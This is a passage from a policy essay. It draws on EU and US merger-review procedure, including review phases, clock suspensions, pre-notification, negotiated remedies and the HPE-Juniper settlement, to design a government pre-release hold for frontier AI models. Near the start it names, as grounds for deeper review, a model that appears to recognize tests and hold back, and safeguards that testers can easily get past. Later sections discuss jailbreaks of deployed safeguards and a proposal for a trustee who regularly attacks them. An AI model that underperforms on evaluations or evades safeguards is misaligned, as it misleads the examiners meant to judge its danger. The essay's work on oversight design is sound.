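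"Serious doubts" would need a final test to refer to, as it has in merger law. Executive Order 14409 has no such test. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both do, with similar thresholds for damage and casualties. Under either, an examiner could open the second phase if there were a serious unanswered question about whether the released model could cause harm on that scale. The statute should give examples:

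- the model without its safeguards scores well above every model already on the market in a test of attacks on computer systems or help with biological weapons
- examiners get past the safeguards in a way that others could easily repeat
- the model appears to recognize tests and hold back, so that its low scores mean little

A guide like the 25% market share would also help the examiner decide which models to clear. If a model scored no higher than widely available models in any dangerous field, the examiner could presume it was safe to release, much as Anthropic argued in defense of Fable 5. The presumption should apply only if the examiner ran the tests itself, and not to models whose weights are published.

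The statute could also borrow the Article 22 referral for models below the compute threshold. CAISI or a foreign testing institute could refer a small model with surprising abilities to the examiner within 15 working days of learning about it. For mergers, the EU's General Court ruled in July 2025 that this period starts only when someone actively sends the national authority enough information to assess the deal. An AI rule would need the same starting point, because a public announcement rarely contains enough information to tell whether a model is dangerous.

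### Why the merger rate may not transfer

Merger authorities clear 95% or more of deals in the first phase, but that rate is a poor guide to how many frontier models examiners would clear at that stage. Merger officials see hundreds or thousands of deals a year, most of them routine, and have learned which kinds are safe. The Commission's statistics show no simplified clearances before 2000, by which time companies had notified nearly 1,200 deals. If developers submitted twenty frontier models a year, an AI examiner would need about sixty years to see that many.

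Past clearances are also a better guide for mergers than for AI models. A merger between two cement companies resembles earlier ones, and the harm from a mistake is mostly limited to their customers. A new frontier model may be more capable than anything the examiner has tested, often by design. If the examiner misses a dangerous ability, the model could also harm people far beyond the developer's customers. The examiner should therefore need less evidence than the Commission does to open a second phase.

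An AI examiner could send a large share of models to in-depth review because it would receive few submissions. At the European rate of 1.8%, twenty submissions a year would produce one in-depth review about every three years, and the staff would have little chance to become good at them. If half the models went to a sixty-day second phase, the examiner would have ten such reviews a year, usually with one or two under way at a time. A specialist office could manage that load, although several developers might submit models in the same month.

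How many models could be cleared after thirty days depends on what the law covers. If developers had to submit cheaper versions and routine updates of models already examined, most submissions could probably be cleared quickly. If the law covered only each company's most capable new model, the first phase might clear very few. In that case, a model that set a new high score in a dangerous field could go straight to the full ninety-day review, so that the examiner did not spend thirty days deciding whether to start one.

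## Time that the European deadlines do not count

Under the legal deadlines, a European merger review with every extension ends about seven months after notification. The two in-depth reviews the Commission finished in 2025 took an average of 15.5 months from the announcement of the deal, according to Dechert. Part of the gap comes from stop-the-clock decisions, which suspend the deadline while the Commission waits for missing information. A larger part comes from pre-notification, the period of talks and draft filings before the legal clock starts.

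### How the Commission stops the clock

The Commission normally begins with a simple request, a letter that sets questions and a date for the answers. If necessary, it follows with a formal decision under Article 11(3) of the Merger Regulation. If one of the merging companies then misses the date, the clock stops until the information arrives, as Justus and colleagues explain. Article 10(4) allows this suspension in either phase, and the deadline is extended by the length of the pause. The Commission can stop the clock several times, whereas the American agencies can send only one second request.

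The software company Oracle went through these steps in 2004, during its bid for PeopleSoft. The Commission asked it for information on 7 April and got no reply. The Commission suspended the deadline by formal decision on 14 April, and the timetable did not resume until 7 October, almost six months later.

The Regulation treats suspension as exceptional and sets no limit on its length. But Ormosi's *An empirical analysis of procedural delay in European Commission merger cases (1999-2008)* reports that the Commission used it in a high proportion of cases even in the early years. According to *Rhino*, Linklaters' set of statistics on EU reviews, the average Phase II case took nine months in 2012 and sixteen in 2021, including pre-notification, and more frequent suspensions explain part of the increase. The pandemic distorted the figures for 2020 and 2021, but the average for 2017 to 2019 was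 already 34% above that for 2012 to 2014. By 2025 suspension had become routine. A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?* reports that the Commission used it in each of the few Phase II reviews it opened or concluded that year.

The longest pauses exceed the maximum length of Phase II, which is 125 working days without a pause. When the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri tried to buy the French yard Chantiers de l'Atlantique, the review was paused for 216 working days before the companies gave up, according to Dechert. Dechert treats the case as an outlier, partly because it was so political, but another shipbuilding merger, between Hyundai and Daewoo, had also been on hold for more than 200 working days by early 2021.

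The clock can stop without a dispute between the companies and the Commission. Cook (2017), in *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation*, notes that some suspensions have the companies' implicit assent. The Regulation limits agreed extensions, so companies that want longer to negotiate may be content to miss a date for answering. The number of suspensions is therefore weak evidence of whether companies are slow to answer or officials ask for too much.

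### Mars and Kellanova

In August 2024 the food company Mars announced that it would buy Kellanova, which makes Pringles, for $35.9 billion. The companies expected to close in the first half of 2025. The European Commission opened Phase II on 25 June 2025 because it feared that a larger range of brands would let Mars demand higher prices from retailers (Willkie, *European Commission launches Phase 2 of its investigation into Mars-Kellanova merger*, 2025).

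| Date | What happened | Legal clock |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Mars announces the deal | Not started |
| About 16 May 2025 | Mars notifies the Commission | Starts |
| 25 June | Phase II opens, with a decision due by 31 October | Running |
| 28 July | The Commission stops the clock | Stopped after 21 of 90 working days |
| 5 September | A trade journal reports that the clock is still stopped | Stopped |
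| About 15 September | Mars has supplied the information; the new deadline is 19 December | Restarts |
| 7 December | The Commission clears the deal without conditions | Ends |

The approximate dates come from counting working days. Phase I lasts 25 working days, which puts the notification at about 16 May. *Mars-Kellanova Deal* (BakeryandSnacks, 2025) reports a new deadline 35 working days after the old one, so the pause lasted about seven weeks unless the companies also agreed to a short extension. The clearance date comes from CRA, an economics consultancy that worked on the case, and may be off by a day or so because it falls on a Sunday.

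Nearly sixteen months passed between the announcement and the clearance, but the legal clock ran for only about 155 days, or a third of that time. Roughly nine of the other months came before notification. The Commission did not cause all of that delay, because Mars needed some of those months to prepare its first draft. How many is unclear, since nobody has published the date on which the talks began.

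The seven-week pause is also hard to judge. The Commission said only that Mars had failed to supply "an important piece of information" by the deadline, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Mars-Kellanova* (2025). Fusaro found no European news report identifying the information (*European Regulators Pause Mars-Kellanova Approval Process*). Mars may have been slow, or the Commission may have asked for more than anyone could produce by then.

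### What the courts require

A company can challenge an Article 11(3) decision in court. The main judgment on such challenges is the Court of First Instance's *Omya AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2009). Omya, a Swiss company, brought the case after the Commission demanded information from it on 8 March 2006. The outcome depended on whether the Commission needed the information, whether the demand was proportionate and made within a reasonable time, and whether the Commission had misused its power.

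Omya lost its case. The Commission may request only information it needs for its review, but the court's test was whether officials could reasonably have believed at the time that they needed it. The court also let them demand corrections to earlier answers if the errors might affect their assessment. These limits would rule out a request made only to gain time, but few others.

The judgment came almost three years after the decision, long after the merger review had ended. A company in the middle of a deal is nearly always better off finding the missing data than suing.

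### Before the clock starts

Phase I begins only once the notification is complete. A company gains nothing by filing too early, so its lawyers first settle the notification's contents with the Commission's case team.

The companies ask for a case team, send a briefing paper and then submit a draft of the notification form. The team replies with questions, and the companies' lawyers send a new draft. This usually takes several rounds. The team may ask for market shares calculated in several ways or for large numbers of internal documents. When it considers the draft complete, it tells the companies that they may file.

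For simple deals this can take only a week or two, according to Justus and colleagues. The Commission then typically clears them in about 16 working days, as Mondaq's *Merger control reviews speed up at least for straightforward cases* reports. Cook, a lawyer who represents merging companies, measured a longer period, from the public announcement to the formal notification. In simplified cases it averaged 46 days in 2005 and 65 in 2016. In ordinary Phase I cases it went from 60 days to 112. His figures for Phase II cases go back further:

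| Year of notification | Announcement to notification (days) | Announcement to decision (days) | Share before notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | 54 | 206 | 26% |
| 1996–2000 | 74 | 230 | 32% |
| 2001–2005 | 102 | 280 | 36% |
| 2006–2010 | 104 | 290 | 36% |
| 2011–2016 | 127 | 337 | 38% |

Cook counted from the announcement because only the Commission and the companies know when they first spoke. This overstates the length of the talks if the companies were slow to begin them, and understates it if they began in secret before the announcement, which he thinks is more common. He also left out periods of five days or less and periods of more than 300 days. His estimates of the length of talks are therefore rough, but these problems are unlikely to have produced a rise that lasted 25 years.

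In the two Phase II cases that ended in 2025, pre-notification averaged 8.4 months and the formal review 7.1 months, according to Dechert. Companies that obtained clearance with remedies in Phase I that year had spent an average of ten months in pre-notification, although the law limits the formal review in such cases to 35 working days. Two such cases in the second quarter of 2026 were faster, taking about 7.8 months from announcement to decision.

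### The case for a long preparation

The Commission has good reason to insist on a complete file. If it misses a deadline, the merger is cleared, so spending half of a five-week review collecting basic facts would be too risky. A 2006 court judgment also added to its work by requiring it to prove the facts behind a clearance as well as those behind a prohibition. Major decisions can now exceed 500 pages, three or four times their length around 2001.

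Some companies prefer long talks too. They can answer the Commission's concerns and even discuss remedies before they notify, and so avoid Phase II. Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp may be an example. The deal spent 191 days in pre-notification before the Commission cleared it in Phase I, so about 85% of the time passed before the Commission's deadline began to run.

Cook accepts both explanations but does not think they account for the whole increase. Pre-notification has also lengthened in simplified cases, where the Commission writes no reasoned decision. It kept lengthening for ten years after 2006, although he saw no further change in what the courts demanded. Only 4% of Phase I clearances between 2011 and 2016 involved remedies, so companies that chose long talks to avoid Phase II cannot have moved the averages much.

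Cook mainly complains that companies can learn little from the published deadlines about how long they will wait. By his figures, the basic legal periods made up only a quarter to a third of the total wait. Companies cannot avoid this by refusing to talk to officials, who could declare the notification incomplete. In 2014 the Commission accepted that deals between companies with no overlapping or related markets might not need any talks, but Cook found that case teams were often reluctant to do without a draft.

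Slow talks before notification can even change the result of a review. When two mergers affect the same market at about the same time, the Commission examines them in the order in which the companies notify them. It ignores the second merger when it judges the first, but it judges the second as though the first had already happened, and so in a more concentrated market. If the Commission's case team keeps asking a company questions before it notifies, a competitor may notify first.

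The defence justifies checking that the file is complete, and it probably justifies months of preparation for a complicated deal, but it does not justify letting the Commission take as long as it likes to accept a draft. By contrast, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has set itself a target of 40 working days for pre-notification, down from an average of 65, according to A&O Shearman. The target is not binding and depends on prompt answers from the companies.

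### The reform of 2026

The Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026 that would replace those of 2004 and 2008. They cover how officials judge a merger's effects and leave the deadlines unchanged. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said "We don't change the regulation" (Agence Europe, *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation*, 2026). In September the Commission still expected to finish by the end of the year (Koenig, *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, 2026), and the review was still under way in November.

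The guidelines could still affect the time that the deadlines do not count. Banker's *Еврокомисар Тереса Рибера атакува призивите за разхлабване на правилата за сливания* (2026) lists more early-stage work among the priorities, so that cases do not drag on for years. According to Weil's *Scale on up*, the draft encourages companies to present a merger's benefits early, including in pre-notification. It also asks officials to consider effects on innovation and investment, which are harder to estimate than effects on prices. Dechert warns that this could require more evidence and exchanges with the Commission. If those exchanges happen before notification, formal reviews might get shorter while companies wait just as long.

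### Early tests of AI models

AI developers already have something like pre-notification. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release, as it did with Fable 5.

As in Brussels, outsiders learn little about this stage. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give testers non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when the tests happen, what they cover and what the testers publish. In pre-notification, officials have more power than the companies because they decide when a draft is complete. But under a voluntary testing agreement, a developer can offer testers a few days with a nearly finished model and still release it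 on schedule.

A compulsory hold could reverse this. Suppose a thirty-day hold began only when the examiner accepted a submission as complete, and the developer could release the model if the examiner ran out of time. The examiner would have a strong incentive to ask for months of early tests before the hold began. If a developer refused, the examiner might never accept its submission as complete. The early tests would then be compulsory in practice, although Congress had required only a thirty-day hold.

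Early tests still let the examiner prepare its tools and the developer fix flaws before promising customers a launch date. But an early model may gain new abilities before it is finished, whereas a draft merger filing describes a deal whose terms the companies have mostly settled. The examiner should rely on an early result only if a short repeat of the test on the final version gives a similar score. A bad early result is more useful than a good one because it shows the examiner what to check again.

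### What should start and stop an AI clock

The clock should start on the day the developer submits its certificate of access, unless the examiner finds something missing during the week it has to object. The access that the statute requires should not include participation in early tests, because the examiner could use that requirement to delay the start.

The order of submissions could matter for AI too, but there it could favor the later developer. If the examiner presumes a model safe when it is no more capable than models already available, a developer could gain by waiting for a competitor to release first. The examiner should therefore compare each model with those available on the day of submission. A developer could still delay its submission, but it would not benefit from a competitor's release during its own hold.

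Missing access should stop the clock only if it prevents a test. The standard of "an important piece of information" is too vague, as the Mars case shows. The examiner should have to state in writing which test it cannot run and why. The clock would clearly stop if a developer withdrew access to the model version without safeguards or cut the examiner's computing power. It would usually keep running if a document on company policy was late, unless the examiner needed the document to design a test.

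The pause should begin with the examiner's notice and end when the access works again, even if the examiner takes several days to confirm that it does. The outside official who rules on refusals of access should also settle disputes about pauses, since a court judgment like the one in Omya would come years too late. The clock should keep running if the government's own computers fail, because otherwise an office with poor equipment could lengthen every hold. The examiner might then lose days it needed for a dangerous model, but it could make them up in the second phase.

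### Which days to publish

If the yearly figures that De Mooy proposes covered only the hold, they would have the same weakness as the Commission's 25 working days. For each model, the government should also publish:

- the first day on which its testers had access to any version
- the day of submission, and the day on which the submission was complete
- the dates of each pause, with the kind of access that was missing
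- the end of the hold and the day of release

Suppose a developer gives testers an early version on 1 March 2027 and submits the final one on 10 May. The hold lasts thirty days, but a fault in the developer's system stops the clock for six, and the developer releases the model on 15 June. The official hold would be thirty days, but the government would have been involved for 106.

The government could wait until release to publish the dates, so that competitors did not learn about unfinished models. If a developer abandoned a model, the government could include its dates in an annual total without naming it. It could publish the dates even if the tests were secret, because, as De Mooy argues, classification should protect a review's technical findings and not its existence, length or outcome. If early testing grew longer every year while the hold stayed at thirty days, Congress could ask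 whether the examiners needed a longer hold or were demanding too much before the hold began.

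## Conditions negotiated during the wait

About half of the deals that the European Commission investigates in depth end in a negotiated agreement, and the American agencies settle many of their cases too. An agreement is attractive when a large merger harms competition in only a few of its markets, because the companies can fix the problem there and keep the rest of the deal.

Lawyers divide remedies into structural and conduct remedies. In a structural remedy, the companies sell a business so that its new owner can replace the competition that the merger removes, as GTCR did when it sold some of Biocoat's assets. In a conduct remedy, they keep the business and promise to behave in a certain way, as Microsoft did when it offered European players free licences to stream Activision's games. The new owner of a sold business has its own reasons to compete, whereas a merged company that has only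 made a promise still has a reason to hurt its rivals, and someone has to check for years that it is keeping its word. Enforcers in the last three administrations have generally preferred structural remedies for this reason, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

### From the offer to the order

In the EU, the companies must normally make a written offer by the twentieth working day of Phase I or the sixty-fifth of Phase II. Officials then run a market test, sending a version without business secrets to customers and competitors and asking whether the remedy would work. Competitors know the industry, but they may also hope to weaken the merged company or buy its assets cheaply, so officials can't simply accept their answers. With the extensions for remedies, a last-minute offer leaves about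 15 working days for this in Phase I and 40 in Phase II. American law sets no deadline for offers.

If the companies are selling a business, the agency has to approve the buyer. It may insist on an upfront buyer, meaning the companies can't close their own deal until an approved buyer has signed a contract. Otherwise they may close first and sell the business later, usually within about six months in Europe. Requiring an upfront buyer delays the merger, but it puts the risk of finding no suitable buyer on the companies rather than their customers. If the companies close first, the business may also lose staff before it is sold.

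The bargain then becomes binding in one of three ways. The European Commission writes the companies' commitments into its clearance decision. The FTC's commissioners vote on a consent order and invite public comment, and no judge is involved. The Justice Department has to ask a federal court to enter the settlement as a judgment. In all three systems, the authority can appoint a monitoring trustee, an independent person or firm that the companies pay to watch them and report to the authority. If the companies miss the deadline for a sale, a trustee can sell the business for them. Some orders let the trustee sell a more valuable business (a "crown jewel") instead, which gives the companies a strong reason to finish the original sale on time.

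### Court review under the Tunney Act

Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 after a scandal over a merger settlement. The Nixon administration had let the conglomerate ITT buy the Hartford Fire Insurance Company in return for selling several smaller subsidiaries, and ITT had supposedly offered to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention. Senator John Tunney wanted judges to stop acting as a "rubber stamp" for such settlements.

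Under the Act, the Justice Department must publish a proposed settlement at least 60 days before it takes effect. It must also explain its likely effect on competition and describe the alternatives the department considered. The public can comment, and the department has to reply. The companies must disclose their contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those between their lawyers in the case and the department. The judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. But the judge can't order a better one, and the Act doesn't stop the department from dropping its case if the judge rejects the settlement.

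### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second and third largest American suppliers of wireless networks for big organizations. Together with Cisco, the largest, they had more than 70% of the market. The Justice Department sued to block the merger on 30 January 2025, according to its notice in the Federal Register. The court order describes the talks that followed.

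| Date in 2025 | Who | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | HPE | License Juniper's AI software for managing networks; invest more than $70 billion in the United States |
| 16 May | Department | Sell the Juniper business that includes its wireless networks |
| 4 June | HPE | License the software and sell Instant On, a line aimed mainly at smaller customers |
| 10 June | Department | Sell the Juniper business, as before |
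| 26 June | HPE | License the software; limit price rises to inflation for a year |
| 27 June, early morning | HPE | Add Instant On again; a $70 million fine for breaking the price promise |
| 27 June, final | Both | License the software and sell Instant On |

HPE and the government settled less than two weeks before trial. Merging companies often offer more as a deadline approaches, such as a trial or the outside date in their contract, because an imperfect deal is worth more to them than none. HPE's offers broadly fit that pattern, although it briefly dropped Instant On from them at the end. But the government conceded far more than HPE did. It had demanded Juniper's whole wireless business and accepted a product line that, by one estimate, had 0.1% of the market.

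The change of negotiators probably explains more of this than the deadline does. Antitrust Division officials had told HPE that a licence was inadequate. HPE then appealed to the department's political leadership, with help from lobbyists close to the administration, and the division's staff appear to have had no part in the talks after 10 June. The department later fired two of the division's senior officials for what it called insubordination. One of them, Roger Alford, said he learned afterward that this was punishment for objecting to the settlement.

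Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the case to oppose the settlement. Their investigation showed that the parties had broken the Tunney Act twice. HPE had not disclosed contacts with the CIA, the Defense Department and other security officials, and the Justice Department had claimed that its only alternative was a trial, although it had considered a larger sale, the investment plan and the price promise.

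Judge Casey Pitts approved the settlement anyway on 12 August 2026. He accepted that the merger might reduce competition and that the remedy would be of limited help. But he had to compare the settlement with what would happen if he refused it, and the government might then lose at trial or drop the case. The government had grounds to challenge the merger but wasn't certain to win. The merged company's market share would be about 27%, below the 30% at which the Supreme Court presumed illegality in *Philadelphia National Bank*. But under their own guidelines, the agencies presume harm if a merger raises the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares by more than 100 points to above 1,800. This merger would raise it by at least 331 points, to 3,364 or more.

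The review also came too late to protect competition in the meantime, because HPE closed the deal in summer 2025 and the judge did not rule on the settlement until August 2026. In January 2026 he refused to halt the integration of the two companies because the states had not shown that it threatened irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg's *HPE-Juniper Integration Allowed as Judge Reviews Settlement*. One of the states' lawyers had warned that the merger would be harder to unwind once customers were locked into the new products.

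California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the court had approved the settlement under duress, after the administration threatened to dismiss the lawsuit (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*). The order treats dismissal as a possibility and does not describe a threat. Even so, a judge who knows that the government can drop the case has little power to demand better terms. The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that some legal experts wonder whether the Tunney Act still has any practical force. The Act did expose the lobbying, but mainly because the states paid for the investigation.

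The judgment lasts ten years, and the states may still sue to challenge the merger. As of early December 2026, neither an appeal nor a buyer for Instant On appears to have been reported. Critics had objected that the settlement did not require an upfront buyer. According to CRN's *The HPE-Juniper Networks U.S. DOJ Settlement*, HPE had 180 days after closing to auction the licence for the AI software to a bidder acceptable to the government, and would transfer 55 employees to a licensee.

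### American policy since 2021

The Biden administration was wary of such bargains. In 2021 the FTC revived a policy requiring companies that settled a merger case to get its approval before further purchases in the same market, generally for at least ten years. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said in January 2022 that the division should usually try to block a harmful merger instead of accepting a remedy. He argued that settlements too often left customers with the risk that the remedy would fail.

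The agencies became more willing to settle under Trump in 2025, though officials still said they preferred the sale of a business as a remedy. On the day HPE first offered Instant On, William Rinner, the other official later fired, promised in a speech that the division would not "hash out merger settlements over martinis". The department now openly defends its preference for settlements on the grounds that they avoid the uncertainty of a trial and free staff for other cases, according to Boursorama's *Un juge américain valide le rachat de Juniper par HPE*. One of its officials called the states' challenge to the HPE deal a politically motivated masquerade.

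States have started to pursue the cases that the department settles or drops. In March 2026 the department settled a monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation mid-trial, without requiring the sale of its ticketing business, Ticketmaster. About thirty states continued the case and won. In June the department closed its review of Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without conditions, but a dozen states got the deal suspended in July. They settled in September in exchange for concessions (Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*). A company that reaches an easy bargain with the department may therefore have to negotiate another with the states.

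### Do remedies work?

The FTC (2017) reviewed its 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012, which covered 400 markets and 79 divestitures to 121 buyers. For 50 of the orders, staff did case studies, interviewing nearly 200 businesses and collecting sales data from almost as many. They called a remedy successful if competition stayed at its level before the merger or returned to it within two or three years. The FTC concluded that the vast majority of its remedies protected or restored competition. In the case studies, every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, but sales of selected assets, such as a single factory or a set of patents, succeeded only about 70% of the time, probably because the buyer had to build the rest of the business itself.

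These results are encouraging, but the agency was evaluating its own remedies. Before the study began, the American Antitrust Institute warned in *FTC Merger Remedy Study Proposal AAI Comments* (2015) that the proposed design relied too heavily on interviews and lacked clear criteria for success. The institute also doubted that the study could show whether a structural remedy would have worked better where the agency had chosen another kind.

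The economist John Kwoka is more pessimistic. In *Revisiting Structural Remedies*, he argues that widely cited studies of divestitures use weak methods and inconsistent standards of success. He has a point about the standards. The FTC's previous study, of 35 orders from 1990 to 1994, mainly assessed whether the buyer had become a viable competitor, but a buyer can survive without keeping prices down.

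Kwoka's own book collected academic studies of price changes after past mergers. Prices rose by 7.05% after mergers with divestitures and by 16.03% after those with conduct remedies, according to figures quoted in *Rejoinder to Kwoka*. Michael Vita and David Osinski, economists at the FTC, found serious flaws in the size and make-up of his sample, according to *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018). Economists also tend to study controversial mergers, and the agencies don't choose remedies at random, so the companies that accepted conduct remedies may have had more power over prices to begin with. The figures also can't show how far prices would have risen without any remedy.

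The European Commission's *Merger Remedies Study* (2005) assessed whether 96 remedies in 40 decisions from 1996 to 2000 had preserved competition, and found mixed results. A common fault, as the FTC also found, was that companies sold too little for the buyer to compete with.

| Study | Cases | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2005 | Remedies in 40 decisions, 1996–2000 | Remedy achieved its competitive aim | 57% effective, 24% partly, 7% ineffective, 12% unclear |
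| Kwoka's book | Published studies of past mergers | Change in prices | Up 7.05% with divestitures, 16.03% with conduct remedies |
| FTC, 2017 | 89 orders, 2006–2012; 50 in case studies | Competition kept, or restored within two or three years | More than 80% of case-study orders maintained or restored competition, some of them late |

The three studies measure different things, so their percentages don't show which authority did best. The official results are still far better than those Elzinga found for mergers before the HSR Act. Some of the difference must come from more generous grading, but we would also expect a difference if it is easier to sell a business before a merger than to rebuild it afterward.

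Even a sale can go badly wrong. In 2015 the FTC let the supermarket chain Albertsons buy Safeway on condition that they sell 168 stores. Haggen, a chain with only 18 stores, bought 146 of them, filed for bankruptcy within the year, and sold some of the stores back to Albertsons. This happened too late for the FTC's study.

Conduct promises fail differently, because the company may stop keeping them. When Live Nation merged with Ticketmaster in 2010, it promised not to punish concert venues for using other ticket sellers. The Justice Department later accused it of repeatedly breaking that promise, and in 2020 a court extended the settlement by five and a half years. The department needed years of complaints from venues to establish what was happening.

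### The conditions on AI models in 2026

AI developers already release models with conditions, most of which they chose themselves. These conditions limit who gets access, limit what the model will do, or require monitoring of its use.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September. It limits the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic does much the same with Mythos 5. The early access for trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 and the two-week preview of GPT-5.6 are also restrictions on access, but they end when the public gets the model.

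Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, is an example of a limit on what a model will do. Anthropic also stores Fable customers' data and has promised to report significant jailbreaks, which are both monitoring duties.

The end of the Fable suspension in June came closest to a negotiated merger remedy, because officials lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter. But there was no market test by outsiders, no published agreement and no trustee. Customers could not tell which promises Anthropic had to keep, or for how long.

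### Why AI conditions need supervision

AI safeguards are in one respect even less dependable than the conduct promises in merger cases. A company can keep a conduct promise if it wants to, but a safeguard can fail without the developer breaking its promise. It works only until someone finds a way around it, and millions of users can try. Fable's safeguards failed within days of launch, despite long testing beforehand. A divestiture doesn't have this problem, because a factory stays sold even if its new owner struggles.

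Limits on access should work better. A developer can check the identity of a few hundred partners, monitor how they use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. The limits still need supervision, because a partner's employee can share a password and the developer has a commercial reason to keep adding partners. Limiting access also deprives most defenders of tools that could help them find flaws in their own software.

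The closest equivalent to a structural remedy would be removing a dangerous ability from the model itself, for instance by leaving certain biological research out of its training data. Examiners could then test the finished model once, and users would have no filter to get around. But the developer could put the ability back in a later version, and some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. HPE told the department that it could not sell its wireless business because that business was too entangled with the rest of the company. An AI developer could make the same argument about hacking, since a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs is also good at exploiting them.

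Most AI conditions will therefore need something like a monitoring trustee. The examiner could choose an outside testing organization, paid by the developer, to attack the safeguards after every significant update and report serious failures within days. The crown-jewel clause would also be worth copying. If the trustee found a repeatable way past a safeguard and the developer couldn't fix it within a week, access to the affected functions would automatically be limited to vetted users. This would give the developer a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly, and the government would not need to shut down the whole model, as it did with Fable. Merger judgments often last ten years, but an AI condition could end once the examiner found that widely available models had the same ability.

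A developer may also wait until the last days of a hold to make its best offer, as merging companies do. The examiner would then have to accept an untested safeguard or try to block the release. An offer made in the last ten days of a thirty-day hold could extend the hold by ten days, to give the examiner time to try to break the new safeguard. The developer should get only one such extension.

The HPE case also shows the risk of negotiating conditions through senior officials. A few AI developers deal with such officials constantly, and the government wants many things from them besides safe models. HPE offered to invest more than $70 billion in the United States, which the judge found had no connection to the market for wireless networks. Congress should limit AI conditions to the danger that the examiner identified. It should also require the examiner to publish each condition, the alternatives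 it considered and the developer's contacts with officials, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Otherwise rivals and customers could not tell whether a developer had won release by making its model safer or by using its contacts.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the examiner could accept only conditions that take effect before publication, such as removing an ability from the model. The examiner would have to test whether users could restore that ability with modest further training.

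## How the FTC and the Justice Department divide reviews

The FTC and the Justice Department both receive every HSR filing, but only one investigates a given deal. They decide which one through "clearance", in which one agency asks the other for permission to take the case. Until an agency has clearance, its staff do not ask the merging companies or anyone else for non-public information. The thirty-day wait continues in the meantime.

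### Claims and disputes

The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to study the antitrust laws, wrote in *Enforcement Institutions and Processes* (2007) that in more than 80% of the deals reported over the previous five years, neither agency had asked the other for clearance to investigate. In most of the others, only one agency wanted the case and the other agreed quickly.

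If both agencies want to review a merger, the choice depends mainly on which has more experience with the products or the industry. One agency often concedes at this point. If neither does, each agency's staff writes a "claims memo" about its past work in the industry, and the dispute goes to more senior officials, sometimes as high as the FTC's chairman and the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

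Because the test depends on experience, each merger an agency gets to review strengthens its claim to the next one. The commission thought this gave staff a reason to fight for mergers just to protect their position, and even to investigate more than a case required.

### Days lost to disputes

The agencies averaged ten clearance disputes a year in fiscal years 1982 to 1989 and 83 a year from 1990 to 2001, counting mergers and other cases together. The number of reported deals rose by only 74%. The commission could not fully explain the increase in disputes, but some commentators attributed it to once-separate industries converging, which let both agencies claim experience.

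According to data the agencies compiled for a 2002 reform, disputes delayed reviews by an average of 17.8 business days over a 21-month period. Later figures covering seven years show an average of 10.7 business days from filing to clearance when both agencies wanted to review a merger. That average probably understates the delay in serious disputes, because only 92 of the 297 cases were serious enough for claims memos.

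For the two companies that file on Monday 1 March 2027, the first waiting period ends on 31 March. If clearance between the agencies takes 11 business days, the staff can start asking questions on 16 March and have about two weeks left. If it takes 18, they start on 25 March and have six days left. Some clearance disputes have lasted longer than thirty days. After a long dispute, the agency may issue a second request for a deal it has barely examined, or the buyer may refile and wait another month.

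Thompson (2002), an FTC commissioner, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* that the agencies were already resolving clearances faster. The share resolved within nine business days had risen from 53% to 63%, and only 1% of requests between 1995 and 2001 took more than twenty. These figures are compatible with the long delays because Thompson counted all requests, while the 17.8-day average covers only disputes. But the commission found that disputes often concerned the largest mergers, so the rare delays affected some of the most important deals.

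### The 2002 agreement

In August 2001 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, and the head of the Antitrust Division, Charles James, began working on a faster system for dividing reviews, which they announced on 5 March 2002. For the first time, according to the FTC, the agencies formally divided whole industries between them. Each had the right of first refusal in its own industries, but the other could still ask for a case there. If they disagreed, an arbitrator would decide within ten days of the request.

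Senator Ernest Hollings objected to some of the allocations. Next TV's *Hollings Crushes Merger-Review Deal* quotes him as saying that the FTC "protects the public interest", whereas the Justice Department "is looking for crime". This was a poor description of the department's merger work, which consists of civil cases under the same Clayton Act that the FTC enforces. But Hollings chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled the department's budget. James withdrew from the agreement on 20 May, ending it after eleven weeks, and The Middle Market reports that he cited "the prospect of budgetary consequences for the entire Justice Department".

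James maintained that the agreement had worked. He said in Next TV's *Justice denied as Hollings prevails* that while it was in force, investigations began within days and the agencies had no clearance disputes. The agreement lasted only eleven weeks and James had negotiated it himself, but the commission also concluded that it had sped up clearance. The list of industries mostly followed existing practice, but publishing it gave Congress something specific to oppose.

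### A nine-day deadline

In 2007 the commission recommended a similar new agreement and a law giving the agencies about nine calendar days after a filing to decide which of them would investigate. In the example, they would have to decide by 10 March, leaving three weeks for the first review.

The commission did not choose a tie-breaker. An arbitrator could pick the agency with more experience in the industry but would need time. A coin toss or a rule based on odd and even file numbers would settle the matter at once but might send the case to the less experienced agency.

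The proposed law would have set no penalty for missing the deadline, because the commission feared that letting companies close a harmful deal when the agencies were late would hurt customers. One member doubted that a deadline without a penalty would have much effect, and another wanted to fine the agencies. Congress has not added a clearance deadline to the Act.

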